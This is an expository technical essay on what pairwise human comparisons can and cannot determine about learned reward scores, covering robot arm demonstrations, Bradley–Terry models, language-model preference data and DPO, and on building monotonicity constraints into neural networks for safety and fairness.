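A trace has to begin where the property is strongest, so to teach "too close to a person" on a real robot, someone must first place the arm in front of a person's face. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) avoided this by moving a virtual arm seen through a headset, in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*. They repeated three of the lessons both virtually and physically on a different model of arm and got comparable errors. In both versions, the learned zone around the person was wider than the formula's. They suggest the teacher, one of the researchers, wanted more distance than the formula allowed. The score reaches zero wherever the teacher stops, so a teacher who stops farther from the person produces a wider zone.

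Moving the arm also changes several things at once. If a cup stands beside the laptop, every movement away from one is also a movement away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato tested this situation in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), and none of their models could learn from arm movements alone that only the laptop mattered. The researchers then replayed the same arm movement while the teacher moved the laptop, so only the laptop could explain the difference. A model that takes in each object's type and its position relative to the gripper learned roughly the right concept from these edits. The original network from 2021 didn't, and two graph networks, which infer the relations between objects, learned zones that were too wide.

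Ngui and colleagues also added "no preference" traces, along which every state should score the same. They used these to teach a robot to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The graph networks did well on this task, with almost no error for the closed cup. The researchers gave all the traces themselves, so it isn't yet known whether other people would think to move the laptop instead of the arm.

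All of these robots receive the objects' exact coordinates. A depth camera supplies a cloud of points instead, and learning from that takes far more data. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) solves this by going back to yes-or-no labels. The robot asks questions about simulated scenes, such as whether one object is near another. It learns the concept from the simulator's exact coordinates, uses it to label 80,000 simulated scenes, and trains a second network to give the same answers from point clouds. After 500 questions, which an expert could answer in about ten minutes, most of the nine concepts reached at least 80% accuracy. However, the answers were simulated, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that the score measures how near two objects are.

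Other recent methods don't require an order either. In *CIVIL* (2025), people use physical markers and spoken or written language to point out what matters. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) describes a robot that learns which features people care about from the behaviours they choose to examine more closely.

### Concepts that describe a whole movement

Softness is a property of a whole movement, not a single position, so nobody can trace a path from "soft" to "not soft". *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) returns to comparing clips for such concepts. A network scores every state in a clip, and these scores are added to give the clip's total. The network is trained with the Bradley–Terry model so that the totals match the teacher's ordering of the clips. About 200 ordered clips were enough to learn two attributes together, such as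 a walking robot's softness and step size. The developers are meant to supply these clips once.

A second model then learns to reward behaviour that scores close to any chosen target. The user watches the robot and asks for softer or longer steps. The system adjusts the target by binary search until the user is satisfied, so the user's judgement serves as the anchor.

Guan and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings, with 20 target behaviours in each. The versions that rank all behaviours on one scale reached the target in 80–100% of trials, after an average of roughly three to six pieces of feedback. A standard method that learns from preferences between clips needed 85 to 162 answers in the three settings where it worked reasonably often. In the fourth, a simulated snake, it succeeded in 5% of trials. These counts exclude the 200 ordered clips, which the developers can collect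 once and reuse for every later user.

Most failures came near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one case the system raised the target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps did not get longer, so the search stalled. The learned score still tracked the true strength of the attribute at both extremes. The failures came mainly from the second model, which had to turn a target score into behaviour.

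## What do comparisons leave undetermined?

Many scores can fit the same comparisons, even when the comparisons contain no errors. If a teacher correctly compares all ten pairs of the five robot clips, from A (100 cm from the person) to E (5 cm), scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 agree with every answer. So do the squares and square roots of those numbers, because neither operation changes the order of the clips. In general, error-free comparisons determine a score only up to an increasing transformation, meaning any rule that always turns a larger number into a larger number. More comparisons of these clips can't narrow the choice, because the teacher has already compared every pair.

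A robot that has to pick the less close of two known movements needs only their order. An average also depends on how far apart the values are, which the order doesn't determine.

### Averages need distances

Suppose an engineer has two policies (rules for how the robot behaves) and wants the less risky one. The first always makes pass C. The second makes pass A half the time and pass E half the time. If the engineer uses the closeness score to measure risk, how the two policies compare depends on which of the three versions the learner happened to learn.

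| Scores for A, B, C, D, E | Always C | Half A, half E | Riskier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 (squares) | 4 | 8 | half A, half E |
| 0, 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 (square roots) | 1.41 | 1 | always C |

All three rows fit the ten comparisons perfectly, and measuring the distances in the clips wouldn't show which row is right either. The mixed policy keeps an average distance of 52.5 cm, against 40 cm for "always C", but most people would probably call the mixed policy more dangerous because half its passes come within 5 cm of somebody.

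Order alone settles some cases. A policy that splits its time between B and D is riskier than one that splits its time between A and C, whatever the distances, because each of its passes is closer than the corresponding pass of the other policy. Order alone can't settle cases where one policy has both the best and the worst outcomes.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what various kinds of feedback reveal about a reward, given unlimited data. Most kinds reveal enough to find the best policy in the environment where the learning took place. But error-free comparisons aren't enough when actions have random results, because the learner then has to average over outcomes.

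The same problem affects games. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) considers players who learn only which of two actions is better for them. These comparisons are enough to identify a player's best reply to the others' moves, but they don't determine the player's regret, which is the total loss from the moves made minus the total loss from the best single fixed action. Barakat constructs two games that match on every comparison. The same sequence of moves has zero regret in one game and regret that grows in proportion to the length of play in the other.

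One way to get the distances is to ask the teacher about the mixtures. Suppose the teacher considers "always C" exactly as bad as a policy with a 10% chance of E and a 90% chance of A. If A scores 0 and E scores 1, C must score 0.1 for the averages to match. On that scale, "half A, half E" averages 0.5, so it is five times as bad as "always C". Skalse and colleagues apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic result that preferences between gambles like these leave only the zero point and the unit of the scale undetermined.

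### What disagreement adds

People who disagree can also reveal distances, if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The three versions of the closeness score predict different amounts of disagreement between neighbouring clips:

| Scores | B closer than A | C closer than B | D closer than C | E closer than D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Squares | 73% | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
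| Square roots | 73% | 60% | 58% | 57% |

With enough answers per pair, the learner can tell which row is right. Skalse and colleagues point out that this makes judges who sometimes err more informative than judges who never do. They add that this depends very heavily on the form of the errors. The chance of a mistake has to shrink as the gap grows, exactly as the logistic function describes. Barakat also considers a judge who errs at a fixed rate, however large the gap. That judge's errors contain no information about the size of the gap.

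The distances between scores also depend on how often judges agree. If the researchers replace a blurry camera with a sharp one, more judges will get the order right and the distances will grow, even though the robot's movements are the same. The scores therefore measure how easily these judges, under these conditions, can tell the clips apart, and two clips that are easy to tell apart may be equally harmless.

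Comparisons don't fix the zero point, however many people answer, because the model uses only differences between scores. Statisticians choose a zero by convention. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the average score to zero, so that an item's worth is its odds of beating an average item. This is convenient for ranking chess players, but it makes the zero depend on which items are in the collection. If someone adds ten near-collisions to the robot's clips, the average rises and every old clip gets a lower closeness score. A clip that scores zero is average for the collection and may or may not be safe.

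The one exception is that comparisons fix the zero point when they include an option whose value is already known. Skalse and colleagues let the judge compare a clip of behaviour with an empty clip, in which nothing happens and the total reward is zero by definition.

### When nobody disagrees

Unanimous judges cause a different problem, because they make the fitted scale grow without limit. Suppose ten people compare D and E, and all say that E is closer. A score gap of 5 gives each answer a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable, so a bigger gap always fits better.

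The general condition for finite scores goes back to Zermelo. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. As Newman explains, a best-fitting set of finite scores exists only if the arrows lead from every item to every other, directly or through other items. Perfect comparisons of the five clips don't meet this condition, because every arrow runs from a closer clip to a more distant one and none leads back.

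A single mistake can make the best-fitting scores finite. If ten people each compare all ten pairs, and one of them mistakenly calls A closer than E, the scores of neighbouring clips differ by about 2.3 or 2.4. That one wrong answer in a hundred determines the whole scale. The nearly equal gaps don't reflect the real distances, which shrink by 40, 20, 20 and 15 cm from one clip to the next.

Newman's remedy is a mild assumption that, before any comparisons, an item's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This affects the fit in the same way as giving every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average item. The scores then stay finite, but unanimous answers still don't show how far apart two items are, because the gap between their scores depends on how many people the researchers asked. If D and E are the only clips, ten votes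 for E put them 2.8 apart and a hundred put them 4.8 apart.

Language-model developers routinely face this problem because their datasets usually contain one judgement per pair, which makes every pair look unanimous. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the scores don't grow without limit in practice. A neural network has to give similar scores to similar responses, so it can't widen each gap independently, and this helps keep the differences finite and meaningful. The distances therefore depend partly on the judgements and partly on which responses the network treats as similar.

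### When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit

The discussion so far assumes a given model. Pukdee and colleagues start from the data and ask which preferences a set of comparisons contains and what a model learns from training on them.

They give a simple recipe for comparisons that fit the model exactly. Draw the winner of each pair from one pool and the loser from another, with neither draw affecting the other. The right score for an example y is then

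r(y) = log [ p₊(y) / p₋(y) ]

where p₊(y) is the share of winners that are y, and p₋(y) is the share of losers that are y. Suppose E makes up 40% of the winners and 10% of the losers, while D makes up 30% of the winners and 15% of the losers. The record "E beats D" then turns up with probability 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06, and "D beats E" with probability 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. The odds are 2 to 1 in favour of E. The formula gives E a score of log 4 and D a score of log 2, and the difference, log 2, corresponds to exactly those odds.

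When developers make pairs by taking good answers from one model and bad answers from another, the score therefore measures how much more typical an answer is of the first model than of the second. The formula doesn't apply to raw counts in every dataset, though. If a researcher chooses the pairs before asking for judgements, a clip that is compared only with distant clips will win every time, whatever its own distance. Pukdee and colleagues also warn about preferred answers made by editing the rejected ones. The winner then depends closely on the loser, and the model may not fit.

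When the model doesn't fit the comparisons, training still finds the closest-fitting scores, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. More frequent pairs count for more, so the same judges' comparisons can produce different scores if researchers collect a different mix of pairs.

Suppose Barakat's fixed-rate judge presses the wrong button 10% of the time on every pair of clips, and compares all pairs equally often. The judge then picks E over D 90% of the time, and E over A 90% of the time too. No Bradley–Terry scores can match this, because the model requires the odds for E against A to equal the product of the odds for the neighbouring pairs between them. The best fit predicts between 73% and 76% for neighbouring clips, and 99% for E against A. It gets the order right, but the distances between its scores come from the model's assumptions.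 Comparing the predictions with the judge's actual answers would expose the problem, if each pair had enough answers.

In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues altered artificial preferences that fit the model so that they no longer fit it, but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. Training approached those scores in both cases. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 points for the altered ones. More data reduced both errors, but part of the error for the altered preferences comes from the model itself and would remain with unlimited data.

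### Which pairs to compare

Pukdee and colleagues identify the *margin*, the gap between two examples' true scores, as one of two factors that govern how much data a learner needs. If a learner's estimate of the gap is off by 1, it will still order the examples correctly when the true gap is 3, but may reverse them when the gap is 0.5.

The other is *connectivity*, which measures how well the compared pairs determine the score on the examples that matter. Take two candidate scores, f and g. Find how much they disagree about the gaps in the compared pairs, and divide by how much they disagree over the test examples:

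connectivity = the smallest possible value of [ average of (gap in f − gap in g)² over compared pairs ] / [ variance of (f − g) over test examples ]

If the teacher compares A, B and C with each other, and D with E, but never across the two groups, the learner could add 10 to the scores of D and E without contradicting any answer. The top of the fraction is then zero, and so is the connectivity. In an example from language models by Kaufmann and colleagues, people compare poems with poems and code with code, so the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

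The two quantities come together in a guarantee about accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learner puts in the right order. For any gap k,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − c × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

Here c is a constant, and the complexity term shrinks as the amount of data grows. Halving the connectivity doubles the deduction, and halving k quadruples it. This is a worst-case bound, so a learner may do much better. In simulations with 16 items, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy could be poor even when connectivity was high. Choosing pairs to improve connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

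Pukdee and colleagues then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on one of the four, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

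SHP beats the two safety-focused datasets despite having the smallest margins, and connectivity may explain why. The evidence is fairly thin because there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF even though its connectivity is much lower. UltraFeedback also has the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. Still, it seems sound to warn practitioners that comparisons of harmful answers may do little to determine the order of ordinary ones.

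### Choosing the best language model

The averaging problem also arises when developers choose between language models, because one model can be better on some prompts and worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method is guaranteed to select the best model if its only data are choices between two answers to the same prompt.

The proof that comparisons can leave the preferred model undetermined needs only two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to prompt 1, and the second gives the better answer to prompt 2. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers the first model, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. Both would produce the same comparisons, so a training method that uses only those comparisons has to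 select the same model for both, and one of them gets the model they don't prefer.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far more valuable.

The theorem assumes that the developer has a single consistent set of preferences, so it doesn't depend on people disagreeing. These preferences cover every pair of models, are transitive and continuous, and never reverse when both options are mixed with the same third option. Under these conditions, a model's value is the sum of the average values of its answers across prompts. The theorem also covers every possible preference and every possible set of models. It shows that a method must sometimes fail, but not how often.

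Whitfill and Slocum tested whether knowing the strength of a preference helps in practice. They asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, and collected over 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that each judgement took only about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The researchers then modified DPO (direct preference optimization, a common form of preference tuning) to match the stated amounts, and compared it with the ordinary version.

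In the most direct test, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge whole models as well as single answers. The version of DPO with payments favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, against 83% for ordinary DPO, so order alone was usually enough. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the version with payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs for this test and expanded one that looked promising, which may make the difference look larger than it is.

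Full training gave weaker results. On new pairs, the two methods identified the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% with payments and 51.1% without), barely better than guessing. Weighting each pair by what people would pay gave 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the payments raised the share of wins from 3.8% to 5.9%, so both models nearly always lost. The results also depended heavily on one training setting. With a different value, the first comparison was 65% against 50%. The payments seem to shift training towards the differences people care about, but it is hard to say by how much.

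### Can disagreement supply the missing strength?

Defenders of ordinary comparisons can reply that the theorem assumes error-free answers, whereas real judges sometimes change their answers, and how often they do so reveals how large the difference between two options is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) states that this works if many random Bradley–Terry choices on each pair all come from one set of values. Fitting the model then recovers those values up to an additive constant, so the learner can pick the best option.

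The reply fails when the judges have different values. Suppose 70% of judges get 0.2 units of value from answer X and nothing from Y, and the other 30% get 1 unit from Y and nothing from X. Answer Y is worth more than twice as much on average, 0.30 against 0.14. If each judge chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with score differences equal to 5 times the differences in value, the first group chooses X 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so X wins 51% of the votes. This happens because the logistic curve flattens at the ends, so a strong preference can't add much more to the vote than a moderate one.

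Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable if each user answers only one question. With the same multiplier of 5, any method will achieve less than about 40% of the best possible average value in its worst case. A population whose members mostly agree would lose far less.

Whitfill and Slocum object to the reply even when there is only one judge. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs produce close to 100% agreement, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same size. This is probably the most serious objection for safety, because people often agree about the worst behaviour.

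Their statistical evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is less convincing. They found that the payments cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic curve would, and took this to contradict the model. But the model's logistic curve describes repeated judgements of one pair and doesn't predict how gaps vary from pair to pair. They also report that training on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than training on choices. This shows that the payments contain a pattern a model can learn, though a method trained on payments would be expected to predict them better.

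Simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that ordinary comparisons do recover some strength, but perhaps for a different reason. They trained small networks on 50 comparisons and measured the correlation between the true gaps and the learned ones, where 0 means the network learned nothing about distance and 1 is ideal. Bradley–Terry training reached 0.53 whether or not the simulated judges made random errors. Disagreement can't explain the error-free result, so the network must have inferred the distances from similarities between the items.

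ResponseRank uses response time to estimate the strength of a preference. People tend to answer faster when the difference is large, so the method ranks comparisons by speed and trains the score to give faster answers larger gaps. It ranks each person's comparisons separately, because some people are slower than others, and uses only the order of the times. With simulated response times, the correlation rose to 0.67 for error-free judges and 0.68 for the others. This is consistent with the theorem, because a ranking of whole comparisons ("this improvement matters more than that one") contains information that the separate choices lack.

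Even if comparisons revealed the exact strength of each preference, they would not determine the zero point. If someone would pay $5 to replace one answer with another, we know how much better they consider the second answer, but both could still be unacceptable. Even more is undetermined for language models, because Whitfill and Slocum's result allows a separate constant for every prompt, so a score of 2 needn't mean the same thing on two different prompts. Picking the best model doesn't require knowing these constants, since every model answers the same prompts. Setting one limit for all prompts does require them, so some safety methods add anchors to their comparisons.

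## What does a built-in guarantee of monotonicity add?

A monotonic constraint, which forbids the score to fall when a chosen input rises, amounts to an endless list of comparisons that the model can't get wrong. If z is that input and x stands for all the others, then

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0

Suppose a model scores how dangerous it is for a robot arm to pass a person, based on the arm's closeness and speed, and the designer constrains the score so that it never falls when either increases. A pass at 20 cm then can't score lower than a pass at 40 cm at the same speed.

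However, the constraint allows either order if one pass is slow at 20 cm and another is fast at 40 cm. A teacher who has watched both can say which is more dangerous, so comparisons can settle trade-offs between inputs that the constraint leaves open.

The designer also needs a measurement to constrain. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, note that the method doesn't directly apply to photos or voice signals. For text, a designer could count the insults in a message and require that the harm score never fall as the count rises, but the guarantee wouldn't cover any harm that the count misses. In one experiment, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020, *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*) predicted chest disease from an X-ray and four other facts about the patient. They constrained the model to be monotonic in the patient's age and number of follow-up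 examinations, but left the image unconstrained.

A designer could instead learn a score from comparisons of images and constrain a second model's output to rise with that score. But if the first model misjudges how close the arm is, the error carries over to the second model's output.

### What the guarantee covers outside the data

Suppose people rate how alarming they find the arm at five speeds, numbered 1 to 5, and their average ratings are 10, 18, 24, 28 and 30. The curve 11x − x² fits all five ratings exactly, but it peaks at 5.5 and then falls. A free network that learned this curve would give speed 8 the same score as speed 3, despite matching every rating.

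A constrained network can't turn downward, but it can do almost anything else:

| Shape beyond speed 5 | Score at speed 8 | Allowed by the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows 11x − x² | 24 | no |
| Stays level | 30 | yes |
| Keeps its last slope of 2 per step | 36 | yes |
| Doubles with every step | 240 | yes |

The slope there is still a guess, and it depends on how the designer built the network. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that many monotonic networks use units whose output levels off at both ends. Such a network has a maximum output, so it can't continue a rising trend forever. If that maximum is 30, an alarm set to go off at 35 will never sound, however fast the arm moves.

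### Penalties and certificates

Monotonicity implies endlessly many comparisons, and one early method trains on a sample of them. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996) generated artificial examples, raised one input of each by a random amount, and compared the network's outputs before and after. If the output fell, they added a penalty during training equal to the square of the drop. Nobody has to label these comparisons, because monotonicity already determines the answer.

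They tested the penalty on 666 past credit-card applications, with 500 artificial pairs for each of six inputs. The network's error in predicting defaults was 21.8%, against 24.6% without the penalty and 23.4% when they stopped ordinary training early to limit overfitting. On new artificial pairs, the average penalty fell from 0.0051 to 0.00002, but not to zero. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) describes a later variant that penalises the network point by point and works with any architecture.

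A monotonicity penalty is applied only at the points the designer samples. As Sartor and colleagues note, these usually come from the dataset, so monotonicity may fail elsewhere. In the speed example, a penalty on pairs between 1 and 5 wouldn't prevent the downturn after 5.5.

Violations can be hard to spot even among familiar examples. Liu and colleagues trained a network with such a penalty on COMPAS, a dataset of people arrested in Florida, to predict who would commit another crime. The risk score should never fall when any of four counts of past offences rises. For one person, they plotted the score against each count in turn, and none of the four plots showed a violation. But when they lowered several counts together, they found a lighter record with a higher score.

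They therefore added a mathematical check after training. Their networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero until their input passes a certain point and then rise in a straight line, so the network's slope is constant while the same units are active. An optimisation program searches the combinations of active units for the lowest slope with respect to any constrained input. If that slope is zero or higher, the network is certified. If not, the designer multiplies the penalty by ten and trains again.

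The certificate applies only within stated limits for each input, so a certificate for speeds from 0 to 5 doesn't cover a speed of 8. The search took under four seconds with 100 hidden units, but it gets harder as networks grow, and exact answers become impractical at around a thousand units. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check two layers at a time. This is stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotonic as a whole even if some of its layers aren't.

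### Building the rule into the formula

Other methods guarantee monotonicity whatever the training data. In *Monotonic Networks*, Sill proposed a network that computes many weighted sums of the inputs, all with positive weights, and divides them into groups. It takes the highest sum in each group and then the lowest of those. Raising an input raises every sum, so it can't lower the final output.

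Four straight lines, each in a group of its own, are enough for the speed ratings:

score = the lowest of 2 + 8x, 6 + 6x, 12 + 4x and 20 + 2x

This gives exactly 10, 18, 24, 28 and 30, and continues to 36 at speed 8. Taking the lowest lets the curve bend downward, as here, and taking the highest lets it bend upward. Sill proved that with enough groups and sums, the design can come as close as desired to any smooth monotonic function.

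Sill keeps a weight positive by writing it as e^v and letting training change v freely. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses the same method in a newer kind of network that learns a separate curve for each connection, so that people can inspect the curves one by one.

Sill tested the design on the credit ratings of 196 corporate bonds. Its average squared error was 3.43, against 3.77 for the best ordinary network and 4.09 for a linear model. The firm that supplied the data didn't reveal what the ten inputs meant, so Sill fitted a linear model and took the direction of each constraint from its weights. Sill and Abu-Mostafa had done the same with the credit-card data. In both cases the constraint came partly from the data rather than from independent knowledge, yet it reduced the error. Later researchers had less success with the design, and Liu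 and colleagues write that it doesn't work well in practice.

Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, start from a table of scores at regularly spaced points and fill in the values between them by interpolation. With two inputs that run from 0 to 1, the smallest table has four entries, one for each corner:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0 | 0.4 |
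| Near | 1 | 0.4 |

The numbers are from one of their examples, and the row and column names are from the robot arm. As the arm gets nearer, the score rises from 0 to 1 for a slow pass and stays at 0.4 for a fast one, so it never falls. But for a near pass, it falls from 1 to 0.4 as the arm speeds up, which breaks the rule for speed. Checking neighbouring entries is enough to guarantee the rule at every point in between, so a finite number of inequalities can replace the endless list of inequalities.

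The drawback is that even the smallest table doubles in size with every extra input, so sixteen inputs need at least 65,536 entries. Deep lattice networks, introduced by You et al. in 2017, combine such tables in layers that each preserve the order. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) describes how these networks can constrain some inputs and leave the others completely flexible.

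### Why positive weights aren't enough

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to forbid negative weights in an ordinary network. With ReLUs, however, this allows only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. As the input rises, units switch on but never off, and each one adds to the slope, so the curve can't flatten without a negative weight.

The speed ratings rise by 8, 6, 4 and then 2, so their slope decreases. Such a network's best fit by squared error is the straight line 7 + 5x, which gives 12, 17, 22, 27 and 32 at the five speeds and 47 at speed 8. Adding units doesn't improve the fit. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) shows the same problem with x³ between −1 and 1. A network with 32 units fits the left half, where the curve flattens, barely better than a network with two.

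Their solution is to use three kinds of unit in each layer. The first is an ordinary ReLU. The second is a ReLU flipped vertically and horizontally, −ReLU(−x), which rises to a certain point and then stays level, so it reduces the slope as the input grows. The third rises only in the middle and is level at both ends. With all three, the network can approximate any continuous monotonic function over a limited range.

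Sartor and colleagues proved that the third kind is unnecessary if the layers alternate between ordinary and reversed units, and that four layers are enough. They also found a way to let training choose between the two. Each layer computes

W⁺ReLU(x) + W⁻ReLU(−x) + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The second term is also increasing, because ReLU(−x) falls as x rises and the negative weight reverses its direction. Training can therefore use weights of either sign, and the sign determines which kind of unit each connection gets.

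These improvements are larger on some problems than others. Sartor and colleagues' network reached 69.5% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 69.3% for a plain network with positive weights and older S-shaped units. For heart disease, the figures were 94% and 89%. Runje and Shankaranarayana's main improvement was a smaller network. Their COMPAS network had 2,317 parameters, a tenth as many as Liu and colleagues' network, and was slightly more accurate. But guarantees can also make networks larger. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that some monotonic functions need many more units when the weights can't be negative.

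### What the constraint does to accuracy

Forbidding some functions can improve accuracy if the forbidden ones mostly fit noise. It can also reduce accuracy if the rule is slightly wrong. The available comparisons show small effects in both directions:

| Task | Training examples | Accuracy without constraints | Accuracy with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card applications (Sill and Abu-Mostafa, as a penalty) | 550 | 76.6% | 78.2% |
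| Matching business listings (Gupta and colleagues) | 8,000 | 81.4% | 81.9% |
| Passing the bar exam (Wang and Gupta) | 19,064 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Credit-card default, 24 inputs (Wang and Gupta) | 21,000 | 82.0% | 80.9% |

Wang and Gupta attribute the drop in the last row to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. They may be right, but the drop amounts to about 70 of the 6,000 people in the test set, so the guarantee may have reduced accuracy.

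*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) made a broader comparison, using three popular programs for building decision-tree models and five datasets on loan defaults and bankruptcies. It measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Monotonicity constraints lowered AUC by between almost zero and 2.9%. The drop was usually under 0.2% on large datasets and was largest on smaller ones with many constrained inputs.

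That last finding seems to conflict with Sill and Abu-Mostafa's, whose small dataset benefited most. One possible reason is that they constrained six inputs, while one of Koklev's datasets has 64. A designer who constrains dozens of inputs has more chances to get a constraint wrong. The models also differ, and decision-tree programs may overfit less than a 1990s neural network did.

### Constraints as ethical rules

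Most designers justify a monotonicity constraint by citing a fact, such as that more debt makes default more likely. Wang and Gupta use constraints to state how a model ought to treat people, regardless of the patterns in the data. They consider two principles, that a model shouldn't penalise people for good attributes and that it should favour the less fortunate when everything else is equal. Their examples include fines that never fall as the offence gets worse, and emergency rooms that never give a patient lower priority for having waited longer.

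They found that ordinary models break such rules easily. One neural network used college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law-school admission test, to predict which law students would pass the bar exam. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it gave those with a 2.7 grade average a better chance of passing than those with a 3.5. In the credit-card data, very few people were three or more months behind on their payments, and the ordinary model gave people five or six months behind a lower risk of default than people two or three months behind.

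These errors look like overfitting, but Wang and Gupta point out that accurate data could produce the same pattern. If one large university gave every student a 2.7, students with that grade might really be more likely to succeed than students with a slightly higher one. The constraint would then make predictions less accurate, and a designer who adopts it as an ethical rule accepts the lower accuracy.

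The guarantee protects individuals only when everything else is equal, so it doesn't ensure fair results for groups. Suppose a model scores schools' funding requests and always gives poorer schools 0.1 more than richer ones for a project of the same size. Small projects score 0.3 for poorer schools and 0.2 for richer ones, and large projects score 0.8 and 0.7. If 90% of the poorer schools' projects are small and 90% of the richer schools' are large, the poorer schools average 0.35 and the richer ones 0.65.

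Wang and Gupta proved a limit on this gap. The richer schools' average can be at most C times the poorer schools' average, where C measures how differently the other inputs are distributed in the two groups. In the example, large projects are nine times as common among richer schools, so C is 9 and the limit is very loose. In their experiment with real funding requests, the largest such gap between poverty levels fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points when the model used 28 inputs. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) also warns that error rates in credit scoring can still differ between groups when a constraint fixes the direction of each input's effect.

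### Medicine and safety certificates

In medicine, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses constraints to correct prostate-cancer models whose predictions conflict with clinicians' experience.

Engineers can also use monotonicity to prove that a system will never enter an unsafe state. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) do this in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* for systems such as road networks, where more cars now never means fewer cars a moment later. They also assume that adding cars can't make an unsafe state safe. They train a monotonic network to score every state. Starting states must score below a limit and unsafe states above it, and traffic that starts with a score below the limit must stay below it.

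Both the traffic and the score are monotonic, so the fullest state in a block of similar states is the worst case. If a simulation shows that this state stays below the limit, then all the emptier states in the block do too. The number of simulations can then grow in proportion to the number of variables, whereas with older methods it often grows exponentially. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

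This provides the safety limit that comparisons lack, but only because the engineers specify which states are unsafe. The system must also be monotonic. Alavi and colleagues acknowledge that many systems aren't, because some of their parts suppress others, though any system can be represented inside a larger monotonic one.

### When more stops being better

A monotonicity constraint does harm when the true relation rises and then falls. Suppose a drug's benefit at doses 1 to 5 is 2, 6, 8, 6 and 2. The best dose is 3, and dose 5 is no better than dose 1. If the model is built so that predicted benefit never falls as the dose rises, its closest fit by squared error is 2, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 and 5.5. The model can't represent the decline, even though it is clear in the data, so it rates dose 5 as highly as dose 3, and any higher dose at least as highly.

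*Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019) confirms that a monotonic network stays monotonic even when the function that produced the data isn't. Sill and Abu-Mostafa argue that the constraint can still help if the relation is roughly monotonic and the data are few and noisy, because it may remove more error than it adds. This is reasonable for predicting average defaults but riskier when someone uses the model to choose a dose, because the choice depends on the part of the curve that the model gets wrong.

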